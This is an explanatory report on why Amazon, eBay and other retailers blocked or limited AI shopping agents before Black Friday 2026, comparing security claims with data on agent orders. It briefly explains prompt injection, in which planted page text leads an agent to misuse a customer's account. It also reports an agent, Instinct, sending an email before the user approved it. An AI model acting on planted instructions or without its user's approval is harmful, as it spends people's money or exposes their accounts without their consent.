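# Security and fraud arguments for blocking AI shopping agents around Black Friday 2026

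## What is an AI shopping agent, and how does it buy something on a retailer's site?

An AI shopping agent is software that uses an AI model to search for products, choose among them and sometimes buy them for a person. Like a chatbot, it can recommend a pair of boots, but it can also open the shop's website, put the boots in the cart and pay for them. Some retailers run their own agents, but the disputes of autumn 2026 were about third-party agents, which belong to a company other than the retailer whose site they visit.

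Amazon, eBay and several other companies blocked or limited third-party AI shopping agents in autumn 2026. Some coverage before Black Friday, the day of heavy discounting after US Thanksgiving, which fell on 27 November, presented the blocks as a defence against cyber threats. *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026) reported a National Retail Federation figure that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for holiday shopping that weekend. The figure presumably includes people who only asked a chatbot for gift ideas, so it does not show how many planned to use agents. How convincing the security explanation is depends on the details of a purchase, such as whose password the agent uses and who approves the order.

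### The agents on offer by November 2026

Meta announced Muse on 8 September 2026 (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). Deutscher reported more than 730,000 downloads within five days in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf* (2026). People message Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp, and most uses are free. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can pay through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, so from the start it could in principle buy from any website that took cards and let it in. In early October, Kitson reported in *Meta’s Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users* (2026) that Muse would soon place orders at shops that use Shopify, which supplies software for online stores. When Muse reached Britain in late November, it had eight retail partners, including ASOS, Marks and Spencer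 and Sainsbury's, according to AiSeek's *Meta brings Muse to the UK* (2026).

OpenAI followed Meta on 29 September with dots, always-on agents inside ChatGPT. Only paying customers could use them at first, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), and OpenAI promoted them more for office work than for shopping. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* mentions meetings, travel arrangements and debugging. Shipper (2026) tested a dot for a few days, mostly on email and workplace messages, and reports in *Vibe Check* that it often could not connect to the browser inside the ChatGPT app. It is unclear whether a dot could reliably complete a shop's checkout by November.

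Comet, from the AI search company Perplexity, is older than either and, unlike them, is a web browser with an AI assistant inside. The assistant can look through goods, compare prices and sign in to a person's Amazon account to finish a purchase, according to 凤凰网's *亚马逊，Agent最严厉的父亲* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet in November 2025.

Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, released Grok Bot in beta in August 2026 to subscribers on certain premium plans. eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* (2026) describes it as a workplace tool, but people soon tried to shop with it. In mid-October, one user reported that Amazon had blocked the bot, and another that it had booked a flight after being given only a photo of a credit card. Both accounts are X posts retold by 凤凰网, so they are examples of what people tried and don't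 establish how often it worked.

Instinct, from a startup of the same name, has no app. It has its own phone number, email address and cloud computer, and customers text, call or email it as they would a human assistant. 虎嗅网's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026), an interview with the founder on a Chinese business site, put purchases through Instinct at an annual rate of more than $1 billion, about half of it for travel, although new users still needed an invitation. Of these five agents, Instinct has the clearest record of buying at scale, but the non-travel spending may not all have gone to shops.

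### One purchase, step by step

Suppose someone sends an AI shopping agent an ordinary message asking for waterproof walking boots, size 42, for under $150. The agent's AI model turns the message into search terms, a price limit and some shops to try. The agent then opens a browser and starts looking. The customer doesn't have to watch; Meta's Muse, for example, keeps comparing options after the customer has closed the app, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026).

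Next the agent reads the pages it finds. Older price-comparison tools typically followed fixed rules for each site. An agent's browser instead passes the page to the AI model as a picture or text, and the model picks an action, such as choosing a size from a menu. The browser carries out the action and passes back what appears next, and this loop repeats until the job is finished or the agent gets stuck. Because the model takes in everything on the page, it is exposed to prompt injection, which is text planted in a page or message that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. The agent usually needs no account or payment card up to this point, since most shops show their goods to anyone.

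Some shops sell to guests, but on many the customer needs an account, or wants one for the saved address and the member's price. To sign in to it, the agent needs credentials, meaning the username, password or other secret that unlocks the account. The customer can take over the browser and type the password, or have the agent use a browser that is already signed in. The agent company can also store the password and fill it in. Meta says that Muse works this way, with the credentials kept in secure storage where Muse can use them without seeing them.

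Delegated access, a tidier arrangement, gives the agent limited, revocable permission to act in an account without holding the password, but the retailer has to build and offer it. Without it, an agent that signs in as the customer can generally open any page the customer can, including past orders and saved addresses. Using the account without any permission from the customer is account takeover.

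The agent needs no further permission to fill the cart. It picks the size, quantity and delivery date, and mistakes at this stage do little harm because nobody has paid yet.

To pay, the agent can then select a card that the customer has saved in their account with the shop. Instinct uses the customer's own card, according to 虎嗅网. Stripe's Link instead generates a single-use card number for Muse, so the shop never receives the real one. Operator, an early agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, required users to enter payment details themselves, and OpenAI said that Operator did not save them, as Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported.

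The last step is confirming the order, and a careful agent gets the shopper's approval first. Operator paused for the user's agreement before placing an order. GeekRadar reported that Muse asks for approval for each purchase, even if the shopper has already connected the store and saved a payment method. Meta has also put a second agent, Sentinel, on the same cloud computer as Muse. According to Meta, nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval, and Sentinel asks the shopper for permission when needed.

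Agents do not always wait for this approval. Bhatia (2026) reports in *I've been using an AI agent for a month* that Instinct sent a reply to a company's press contact without approval while Bhatia was still working on it. This was a single email and it caused no harm, but the same kind of error with an order would spend the customer's money too early. The retailer would also struggle to catch the error, because on an ordinary website the customer gives approval to the agent company, and the shop receives only a click on the button that places the order.

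If the customer later disputes the payment, the bank may reverse it. This is a chargeback, and the seller often bears the cost.

### Two routes into a shop

The purchase above took the first route, which is to operate the ordinary website as a person would. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes an agent that looks at a page in its own browser and types, clicks and scrolls. The shop does not have to do anything to support this. eWeek reported, for instance, that Grok Bot can sign in to services that offer no API (an interface through which programs exchange data directly). But this route is slow because the agent has to work through pages designed for people. Shipper saw the same problem outside shopping, where a dot's edits in Google Docs "practically crawl in" when it has to make them through a browser.

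The second route is a connection that the retailer provides for agents. The agent skips the page and sends the retailer's systems a structured request, such as a search for men's linen shirts in medium, and they return a list of products and prices. Shopify has a service like this. PYMNTS's *AI Models and Tools* explains that developers can link it to OpenAI's models to build agents that search a store, add items to a cart and generate a checkout link, all without logging in. An agent checkout protocol, an agreed technical format for placing and paying for an order, extends this to payment. OpenAI and Stripe published one in September 2025 that any retailer can use to connect its shop to ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025).

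The routes differ mainly in who controls the agent's access. On the connected route, the retailer chooses what an agent may search, see and order, knows that software is making the request, and can switch the whole connection off. On the ordinary website, an agent can turn up without the retailer's permission. The word "block" therefore applies mostly to the website, since a retailer that doesn't want a connection can choose not to build one. The same agent may use both routes. Muse has connections to partner shops and a general-purpose browser, so a retailer can block Muse from its website and still negotiate a connection with Meta.

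### Where the browser runs

An agent that operates ordinary websites needs a browser running on a computer somewhere. Muse, dots, Grok Bot and Instinct have computers in the cloud, on servers that the agent company owns or rents. ChatGPT's earlier agent mode also ran on a hosted "virtual computer" rather than the user's machine, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. Comet is a browser that people install on their own devices.

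The difference is mostly convenience for the customer, since a cloud agent keeps working with the laptop shut, but it is much bigger for the retailer's site. Every visit comes from an IP address, the number the site uses to send its reply to the right place. A browser at home uses the household's address and usually carries cookies, small files that let the site recognise a returning customer. When the assistant in such a browser clicks on something, the click comes from the same machine and signed-in session as the customer's own clicks.

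A cloud browser tends to look unfamiliar to a retailer. Its address belongs to a data centre, its cookies may be new, and thousands of other customers' agents may be arriving from neighbouring addresses. This makes cloud browsers easier to detect and block in bulk than browsers on customers' own devices. A cloud browser also brings another company into the customer's account, and that company's servers may hold the password and a record of the pages visited. Another company's involvement is less clear-cut when the browser runs on the customer's own device, because the customer is sitting at the machine that makes the visit. Even then, the assistant may send page contents to its maker's servers for the AI model to process.

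### How a site tells programs from people

A bot is any program that uses a website automatically, such as a search engine's indexer, a shopper's agent or a criminal's password-guessing script. Retailers have dealt with bots for decades. They allow search engines' bots because a shop that blocked them would disappear from search results. Unwelcome bots include those that try stolen passwords on one account after another, test stolen card numbers with small purchases, or buy up scarce goods for resale. Scraping, the automated collection of data from web pages, is harder to classify because both price-comparison sites and a retailer's competitors do it.

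Bot detection is the set of checks a site uses to tell programs from people. The simplest is to read what the visitor declares about itself. A browser fetches a page by sending an HTTP request, which normally includes a line of text naming the browser. In agent identification, the agent similarly tells the site what it is and who runs it, ideally in a form the site can verify. Deutscher reported that Amazon's terms of service require agents to identify themselves with a snippet of text in their HTTP requests. But a plain line of text is easy to omit or fake, so sites also check the IP address, run small scripts that examine the browser for signs of automation, and measure behaviour, such as how fast the visitor moves between pages and whether the mouse moves as it would in a person's hand. A site may show a suspicious visitor a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs,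 and it shows a very suspicious one an error page.

A legitimate agent can do badly on nearly all of these. When Muse buys the boots, an automated browser at a data-centre address signs in to an account from a machine new to the shop, goes quickly to one product and pays with a card number created less than an hour earlier. A thief with a stolen password could leave much the same trail. The one-time card protects the shopper but probably makes the purchase look more suspicious, because the card has no payment history with the shop. The difference is whether the account holder agreed to the purchase, but bot detection measures only how the visit looks.

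Agents that run on the customer's own device pass a retailer's checks more easily, but so do criminals who route their traffic through hijacked home computers so it appears to come from an ordinary household. A retailer that loosens its checks to admit these agents will also let in some of those criminals.

A purchase can fail even when the retailer has not banned the agent. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, distinguishes agents that a company has blocked by hand from those that its systems have mistaken for scrapers. The customer may see the same error page in both cases. A report that an agent "doesn't work" at a shop is therefore weak evidence of that shop's policy. A statement from the company or a clause in its terms is much better evidence.

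## Which companies restricted agents before Black Friday 2026, and what reasons did they give?

Company statements and published terms document Amazon's block on Meta's Muse well, but eBay's restrictions only partly. For most other retailers, the evidence is a line or two in a news report, usually without a reason. Amazon cited security among its reasons, but it also claimed a right to refuse any agent, whether or not the agent was safe.

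### Amazon and Muse

Meta launched Muse, its AI agent, on 8 September without telling Amazon that the agent would shop there. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp US only* reports that Meta was the third large company to send AI shopping agents to sellers' websites, after Google and Microsoft. At first Muse could buy from Amazon. The News International's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from checkouts* (2026) describes a test in which Muse bought tank tops while other products were in the basket.

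*Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon then asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from Muse entirely. Meta refused before Amazon imposed the block, according to *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* (Kitson, 2026). MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026) refers to more than one request. Amazon presumably made these requests after the launch, since Meta had given it no warning.

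Amazon blocked Muse on Sunday 20 September, 12 days after the launch. It told Muse users in a pop-up that "continued access by an unauthorised AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use", and that its customers had agreed to those conditions. In the reported wording, Amazon objects to a breach of the customer's agreement and doesn't mention a security risk.

Amazon gave fuller reasons to GeekWire, the technology news site that Bishop writes for. According to The News International, Amazon complained that Meta had not given notice, that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, and that Muse seemed to capture customers' credentials. Only the last complaint describes a direct danger to customers, because anyone who broke into Meta's storage might be able to use any Amazon passwords kept there. The second describes a more indirect problem, since Muse is harder to tell from a criminal's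 bot if it doesn't identify itself. The first is mostly about how companies should treat each other, although notice would have given Amazon time to test Muse.

The News International reports that Muse was "seemingly capturing" credentials but gives no technical evidence, such as a description of how the capture worked, so the most serious complaint rests on Amazon's word.

Amazon's spokesperson put more weight on permission, saying that apps that buy things for customers "should operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". In a statement in International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026), Amazon compared Muse with food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which deal with restaurants and airlines on this basis. But a restaurant can turn down a delivery app because the commission is too high,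 without showing that the app is unsafe, so Amazon's comparison would justify blocking even an agent with perfect security.

The News International asked Meta for comment but printed no reply. The closest thing to a rebuttal is Meta's earlier claim, made at launch, that Muse cannot see login details or card numbers. This doesn't contradict Amazon's complaint, because Meta still stores the password even if the AI model never sees it. The News International also mentions reports that Muse could read users' messages when they had not turned on the necessary permission. Those reports concern a different kind of data, but they make Meta's assurances harder to trust.

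Amazon's policy was also broader than its complaints about Muse. Kitson reports that Amazon bars all outside AI agents from entering its store or buying there. It had already sued Perplexity over Comet, and it blocked Muse less than seven weeks after an appeals court threw out a temporary ban on Comet's shopping agent, a ruling that Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) describe in a legal briefing for retailers. Even if Meta had given notice and made Muse identify itself, Amazon could still have blocked it, and more easily.

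### Amazon and Grok Bot

On 15 October an X user posted a screenshot of Amazon blocking Grok Bot. According to 凤凰网, the warning was that continued access by an unauthorised AI agent broke the terms the user had accepted. Muse users had seen nearly the same wording in September. 凤凰网 also reports that the bot could no longer access the site at all, so the block seems to have covered browsing as well as orders.

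The evidence that Amazon blocked Grok Bot is weaker than the evidence that it blocked Muse. Sakshi Post's *Musk Hints at Amazon Rival After Grok Shopping Bots Are Blocked* (2026) traces the story to a claim on X, and 财联社's *亚马逊封禁AI代理Grok Bot 马斯克快速回应* (2026) attributes it to users' reports. 财联社 has no statement from Amazon about Grok Bot and repeats what Amazon had said about Muse. Amazon may well have had the same complaints about both agents, but its accusation about credentials concerned Muse and could easily be misread as a finding about Grok Bot.

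Still, the site probably blocked the agent deliberately. The screenshot shows a message about AI agents and terms of use, while ordinary bot checks normally produce a CAPTCHA or a plain error page.

Musk's response was mostly commercial. He wrote that perhaps he should start an Amazon competitor, and he told the user to have Grok Bot shop elsewhere, where it might find lower prices. According to 凤凰网, he also promised that SpaceX would cover users' losses if Grok Bot bought the wrong thing or leaked their card details, which concedes that both could happen.

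Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), which quotes an October report in The Verge at length, mentions reports that OpenAI's dots and Instinct's agent could not use Amazon either. These reports link to posts on X.

### eBay

eBay had restricted agents before Muse lost access to the site. In its user agreement it bans tools such as "buy-for-me agents" and "LLM-driven bots" (bots that run on large language models, the AI models behind chatbots) that place orders without human review, according to Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse*. It is not obvious how this applies to Muse. Meta could argue that a person reviews each order, because Muse asks the shopper to approve every purchase. eBay could answer that it bans buy-for-me agents by name, whatever approval they ask for.

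Apetrei gives no reason for the rule. Practical Ecommerce's *Why Marketplaces Block AI Shopping Agents* attributes eBay's and Amazon's restrictions on agent purchases to concerns about security and user experience, then argues that the fight is "almost certainly about control". The article summarizes the companies' security reason rather than quoting eBay on it.

The rule on orders did not stop agents from browsing. For several weeks, a reader of The Verge had Muse compile a daily digest of eBay watch listings. Then Muse stopped retrieving listings and reported that eBay had blocked it. When The Verge tried other searches, Muse sometimes directed it to outside sites that copied eBay's listings. As of 12 November, Muse's access to eBay was inconsistent.

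eBay's spokesperson, Sybille St. Arromand, declined to tell The Verge whether the company had recently introduced new limits on agents. St. Arromand called eBay's approach to third parties selective, said it was in talks with potential partners, and gave unauthorised scraping and the training of AI models on eBay's data as cases in which it had restricted access. After The Verge published its report, St. Arromand clarified that eBay had no blanket ban. It allows AI search, discovery and some agent-assisted navigation, and it blocks unauthorised scraping when it detects it.

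eBay did not explain why Muse lost access, and Meta declined to comment. One plausible explanation is that a program which collects watch listings every day, prices and all, looks a lot like a scraper, even if its only reader is one person who likes watches. In that case eBay's systems may have caught Muse under a rule meant for companies that copy listings in bulk. But eBay may also have decided to shut Muse out, and the inconsistent access fits either explanation. The reasons that St. Arromand did give were about eBay's data. Neither of the statements that Apetrei reports mentions stolen accounts or payment fraud.

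### Retailers that said less

Coach's owner, Tapestry, sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). PYMNTS presents this as one of several approaches retailers have taken to agent access and does not tie it to a particular threat. Tapestry might trust Google's fraud screening more than it trusts an unknown agent on its checkout page, or it might want customers to finish their purchases on its own site.

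凤凰网's *美国AI代理购物迎来“黑五”大考* (2026), a summary of a report by The Next Web, lists the department store Kohl's among companies that limit what agents can do. It doesn't specify the limits or give a reason for them.

Apetrei reports that Target lets agents browse in some instances and blocks them in others, but again gives no reason. This could be a policy with exceptions, or bot detection that catches only some visits. Target does not oppose all agents. In the spring it was preparing a partnership with Google's Gemini, although Parisi (2026) reported that it also warned customers about it.

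The RealReal, which sells second-hand designer goods, updated its bot system after The Verge found in October that a shopper could use Muse to hold an item by repeatedly adding it to a cart. The timing strongly suggests that the report prompted the update, but Apetrei quotes no statement from the company. It is also unclear whether the update blocks Muse entirely or only stops shoppers from using it to hold items this way.

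Companies outside retail restricted agents too. Delta Air Lines prevents them from booking tickets for users, according to Slashdot, and 凤凰网 groups United Airlines with Kohl's, again without giving a reason. The banks JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab confirmed that they block agents from customers' accounts because of security concerns, while Yelp told TechCrunch that it admits only agents covered by its paid data licensing programme. Among the retailers, Amazon came closest to the banks' explanation with its complaint about credentials.

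### Retailers that let agents in

Walmart announced on 21 October that outside agents could shop on its site within a spending limit the customer sets, International Business Times reported. Meta already had an arrangement with Walmart for its agent, Muse. Slashdot lists Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy among the retailers that partnered with Meta and let Muse shop on their sites. QVC also lets agents complete purchases, according to PYMNTS.

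Walmart, like Amazon, is a huge general retailer whose customer accounts are worth stealing, so its decision to admit approved agents suggests that such a company can consider the risks manageable. The risks may still be substantial, since Walmart admits only approved agents and may have decided that extra sales are worth some extra fraud. Retailers that partner with Meta can also still block other agents. Gap, for instance, could admit Muse and block Grok Bot.

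*Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) reported on 22 September that Shopify welcomed Muse just as Amazon was banning it. Shopify has since opened a catalogue of 1 billion listings so that shoppers can set up agents to buy from it, according to Apetrei. But Shopify supplies software to many separate shops and has no single store like Amazon's to protect, so its choice is weaker evidence of what Amazon could safely do.

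### The restrictions compared

The table lists retail restrictions first, then the two airlines' restrictions. "By" marks the date of the earliest report cited here, since the restriction itself may be older.

| Company | What it restricts | Since when | Reason stated | Where the reason comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Muse) | All access | 20 September 2026 | Breach of Conditions of Use; no notice; no identification; apparent capture of credentials | On-screen notice citing the terms; Amazon's statements to reporters |
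| Amazon (Grok Bot) | Apparently all access | By 15 October 2026 | Breach of terms of use | On-screen notice in a user's screenshot |
| eBay (orders) | Orders without human review | Before November 2026 | Security and user experience | Reporters only; the ban itself is in the user agreement |
| eBay (Muse) | Browsing, inconsistently | By 12 November 2026 | None for Muse; scraping and AI training for agents in general | Spokesperson |
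| Coach | Checkout on its own site | By 5 October 2026 | None known | – |
| Kohl's | Unspecified agent functions | By 27 November 2026 | None known | – |
| Target | Browsing, in some instances | By 13 November 2026 | None known | – |
| The RealReal | Unspecified; it updated its bot system | After a report in October 2026 | Agents holding items in carts | Reporters only, from the order of events |
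| Delta Air Lines | Ticket bookings for users | By 18 October 2026 | None known | – |
| United Airlines | Unspecified agent functions | By 27 November 2026 | None known | – |

### Deliberate blocks and accidental ones

Amazon's block on Muse was clearly deliberate, because Amazon asked Meta to withdraw the agent, posted a notice and explained its reasons to reporters. Few of the other cases are as clear. Users reported to The Verge or online that Cars.com and Amtrak had stopped working with their agents, and The Verge took this as a hint that more companies could be quietly blocking agents. But these cases could equally be accidental blocks of the kind Parvez describes, in which a site's systems misidentify an agent as a scraper.

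The broadest figure on the blocks comes from Human Forward, which tested 200 websites and found that about half of the large retailers and popular brands did not allow an AI assistant to complete a purchase, according to 凤凰网. The article does not explain how the testers distinguished a ban from a failed bot check, or whether they asked the retailers. The figure is therefore a reasonable guide to what shoppers using agents might have encountered on Black Friday, but it does not reliably show how many retailers had decided to block agents, and it does not cover their reasons.

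It also misses purchases that fail for other or unknown reasons. 凤凰网 mentions a Muse user who tried to buy windscreen wipers from AutoZone, a car parts chain. The purchase failed, and the article does not give the cause. After a 17-hour wait, Muse suggested that the user order them from Amazon without its help.

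## How much of the Black Friday cyber threat came from shopping agents?

Shopping agents probably accounted for very little of the Black Friday cyber threat. Amazon's complaints in September were about how Muse behaved, not about criminals. In November 2026, however, articles about shops turning AI agents away ran alongside warnings about AI-assisted attacks on shops. On 2 November Parvez gave security as one reason why a site might block an agent, and on 25 November Reuters published *Retailers face rising AI cyberattack threat before Black Friday, many uninsured* (2026). Someone who read both could reasonably conclude that shops were blocking Muse to protect themselves from these attacks.

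Customers' shopping agents are the same problem as attacks on shops only if attackers use the agents, or if there are enough agents to do serious damage themselves.

### What the threat figures counted

Reuters took its main figures from CFC, a cyber insurer. Ransomware attacks on retail, leisure and hospitality businesses are 50% more frequent in November than in an average month, so about an eighth of the year's attacks happen then. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a company's files until the company pays. Blocking Muse leaves a shop just as exposed to ransomware, because criminals have to get the software into the company's internal systems, and a shopping agent visits the same public pages as any customer.

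CFC also found that only 43% of small and medium-sized retailers carry cyber insurance, compared with 81% of financial services firms. An attack would hurt uninsured retailers more, but they are also potential customers for CFC, which sells cyber insurance. Reuters' example of a costly attack is the 2013 breach at Target, which compromised at least 40 million credit cards and happened more than a decade before Muse existed.

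The Reuters headline is about attackers using AI to make their attacks faster and more potent. In Kommersant's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian summary of the story, Sydonie Williams of the cybersecurity company Beazley Security says that AI increases the risks but also allows better defences. Neither point is about AI agents that shop for customers.

Figures from Thales, which sells bot protection, are more relevant. Toneguzzi (2026) reports in *How Cybercriminals Are Targeting Retailers’ Automated Systems Ahead of Black Friday* that "bad bots" made up 41% of the retail web traffic Thales observed. This doesn't mean that 41% of visitors were criminals, since one program can request thousands of pages an hour. Thales also found that retail received 20% of AI-driven bot attacks across all industries, which is different from the share of attacks on retailers that used AI. The figures come from the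 2026 edition of a yearly report, so most of the data probably predates Muse's launch.

The 41% may include some customers' agents, because an agent that operates a shop's pages looks much like the programs Thales tries to catch. But customers' agents don't fit Thales's description of the attackers as people who impersonate employees or internal systems, hoard stock, get goods shipped before fraud filters react, and then resell them for a profit.

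Malicious bots and shopping agents can both hold products in carts without buying them. Thales researchers saw bots do this, which creates artificial scarcity during launches and sales. Shoppers could do the same on a small scale with Muse at The RealReal, since Meta's approval step covers only purchases. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Silicon Santa and the art of outsourcing Christmas shopping* (2026) describes an item waiting in the basket until the shopper wakes up and checks it. A shopper who holds one handbag this way is a nuisance, but does much less harm than a reseller's bots, which can tie up much of a product launch.

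### How many orders the agents placed

Most of the large AI figures from Black Friday describe human shoppers who used AI. Adobe reported that AI services sent US retail sites 91% more traffic than a year earlier, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026). Salesforce had projected that AI would drive $75.8 billion, or about 21%, of the $357 billion in global Cyber Week spending. These figures include people who ask a chatbot about coats, follow a link and buy one themselves. Agents accounted for less than 1% of transactions.

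Forter, which sells fraud prevention to online shops, counts only the orders that agents placed. Its *Agentic BFCM* (2026), on Black Friday and Cyber Monday, reports that agent orders from 26 to 30 November were at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. In the week to 29 November, Muse placed 53% of agent orders, Grok 19% and ChatGPT 18%.

A multiple this large mostly reflects how few orders agents placed in 2025. The value of all orders Forter approved rose 19% over the year. If the number of orders rose about as fast, the agents' share grew roughly 165-fold, so one order in 250 this year would mean about one in 41,000 last year. The multiple also changed quickly. *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) gave it as 115, from slightly earlier Forter data.

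*Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Cheq, which verifies AI shopping agents, recorded a hundredfold rise in agent traffic in the 45 days after the release of Instinct and Muse, though agents started with a small share of traffic. On shops that run on commercetools software, agent traffic quadrupled in a month, according to *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* (Lagonsin, 2026). Traffic is a poor guide to orders because an agent may open dozens of pages, or check a price every morning, without buying anything.

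HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, estimates that Muse was behind about 70% of agents' retail activity at the peak of Cyber Week (Prior, 2026, *Muse Powers 70% Of Agentic Cyber Week Traffic*). Its share of orders on Forter's network was well below that, at 53%. The two companies watch different sites, which could explain the gap, but Muse may also browse more per purchase than other agents.

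Forter, Cheq and HUMAN Security all sell services that shops need more as agents become more common, so they have a reason to publicise growth. Akamai, which also sells bot protection, had already reported a boom in agent traffic during an earlier Cyber Week, while traffic from the crawlers that collect AI training data stayed largely flat. Judging by Forter's multiple, agents probably placed very few orders during that earlier boom.

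Muse clearly had many more users than buyers over the Black Friday weekend. It passed 10 million users about six weeks after its launch in the US and Canada, and about a quarter of them shopped with it, with an average order of about $200, 凤凰网 reported. That makes about 2.5 million shoppers. But agents placed only $20 million of orders through Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to a New York Times report cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). At $200 each, that is about 100,000 orders. Even if Muse placed all of them, each for a different person, only about 4% of its shoppers bought something through Stripe that weekend. Stripe doesn't process every shop's payments, so the full number must be higher.

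### One order in 250, or one in 6,150?

The two published estimates of the agents' share of orders differ by a factor of about 25. 凤凰网 reported that agents completed 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions. Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, put it at about one Black Friday order in 6,150, or 0.016%. It is unclear which shops' orders Manic's figure covers, so any explanation of the gap is partly guesswork.

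The choice of day could explain some of the 25-fold difference. People buy far more than usual on Black Friday, and if their orders tripled while agents' orders stayed level, the agents' share would fall to a third of its usual size. The definition of an agent order could explain more. On Forter's network, only 20% of agent orders in the week of 23 November went through an agent checkout protocol, and agents placed the rest on the shops' ordinary pages. A company that could recognise only the protocol orders would miss four in five. Together the two effects would explain only a factor of 15, and the factor of three for the choice of day is a high estimate because agent orders were rising.

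The share of orders placed by agents also depends on which shops are counted. A shop that blocks agents adds human orders to the total but hardly any agent orders, so a sample that includes Amazon would show a much lower share than one made up of Meta's partners.

The 0.4% figure may also cover more than third-party agents. 凤凰网 puts the agents' share of global spending at 0.2%, half their share of transactions, so the average agent order in that data was about half the size of an ordinary one. Forter found that agent orders were larger, averaging $218 compared with $98 for direct purchases. At those prices, 0.4% of orders would be about 0.9% of spending. Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026) prints both sets of numbers, but they can't describe the same orders, perhaps because the global figure includes many small purchases through the assistants that Chinese shopping platforms build into their own apps.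 Those purchases would be irrelevant to Amazon's dispute with Meta.

As a rough check, Stripe's $20 million of agent orders equals about 0.05% of its $40 billion in total payments over the same weekend in 2025. If agent orders on Stripe were larger than ordinary ones by the same ratio as on Forter's network, about one order in 4,400 would have come from an agent. Growth in Stripe's total since 2025 would make that share even smaller. This is much closer to Manic's estimate than to 0.4%, so Manic's estimate is probably the better guide to third-party agents at Western shops, and 0.4% is a reasonable upper limit.

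Even at the upper limit, agents would account for only a small part of the traffic Thales measured. If agents placed 0.4% of orders and opened ten times as many pages per order as people do, they would produce about 4% as much traffic as human customers. Agents that browse without buying would add to this, but they would have to browse a great deal to approach 41% of all traffic.

### What a block could stop

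Blocking declared third-party agents, those that identify themselves, stops them from holding items in carts, placing mistaken orders or copying listings. It also gives customers less reason to share their passwords with an agent company. These risks are real, but they are different from the ones in the November threat reports.

Blocking declared shopping agents doesn't affect ransomware gangs. It also doesn't affect bots run by criminals and resellers, because their operators don't declare them as shopping agents. The retailer still needs its existing bot detection to catch these bots.

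AI tools were also steering shoppers towards fake online stores set up by scammers, according to CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store*. Amazon can't prevent this by blocking Muse from its own site, and doing so might make the problem slightly worse, because an agent that can't use a well-known shop has to look elsewhere, as Muse did when it lost access to eBay's listings.

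Retailers could reply that agents are few now but won't be for long. On Forter's network, agent orders grew 16-fold between the start of September and the end of November. Another 90 days at that rate would take them from 0.4% of orders to more than 6%, or to about one in 380 if the starting share is one in 6,150. Nearly all this growth came from orders placed on shops' ordinary pages, the route shops control least. These made up 15% of agent orders in the week of Muse's launch and 80% by Black Friday week.

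A repeat seems unlikely, because the 90 days include the launch of Muse, which soon placed about half of all agent orders. Huxiu adds that a low base, new products and wider detection all exaggerate growth. Forter, for instance, first detected Muse in the week of 21 September, about two weeks after its launch. Shoppers are also wary. According to 凤凰网, a Visa survey found that 54% of US adults had used AI for a shopping task but only 23% trusted it to pay for them. But the blocks also hold the numbers down, so the threat from agents could grow if Amazon and others let them in.

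Criminals might also pose as agents. If a shop admits any visitor that calls itself Muse, thieves will start calling their bots Muse. They could also give a stolen card to the real Muse and have it do the shopping. Forter warns that fraud rings already use the same tools as legitimate agents, but it advises shops to judge the identity and intent behind each order rather than block agents along with bots. Forter sells this service, but the advice makes sense because most thieves can keep pretending to be human if shops block agents.

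Banning all agents makes bot detection simpler, because the shop only has to tell programs from people and doesn't need to work out which programs are acting for real customers. This could help a lot on the busiest weekend of the year. The shop also loses few sales while agents place so few orders, especially as some of the customers whose agents fail will come back and buy the item themselves.

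## Do shopping agents put customers' accounts at risk?

An agent that signs in to a shop adds some risk to the customer's account. The agent company may keep a password or an open session that a thief could steal, and a malicious web page could trick the agent into misusing the account. How often either happens is unclear. Both risks are better reasons to stop customers from sharing passwords than to ban agents altogether.

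Amazon raised the problem when it complained that Muse seemed to capture customers' credentials. Spelled out, the argument for blocking agents on these grounds is roughly this:

1. To buy something, an agent obtains the customer's credentials or works inside a signed-in session.
2. Someone can steal that access, or trick the agent into misusing it.
3. The retailer can't tell misuse from what the customer wants.
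4. So the retailer should refuse the agent access.

The argument about account security gives Amazon a reason to keep Muse away from the sign-in page, but Amazon barred Muse from the whole store, including pages that anyone can read without an account.

### What a thief could take from an agent company

How much a thief gains depends on which credentials the agent company stores. A password is the most dangerous to have stolen, because it works from any computer. A stored session is a cookie that keeps a browser signed in, and a limited token is a secret string that permits only certain actions.

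| What the company holds | What a thief could do with it | What stops the thief |
|---|---|---|
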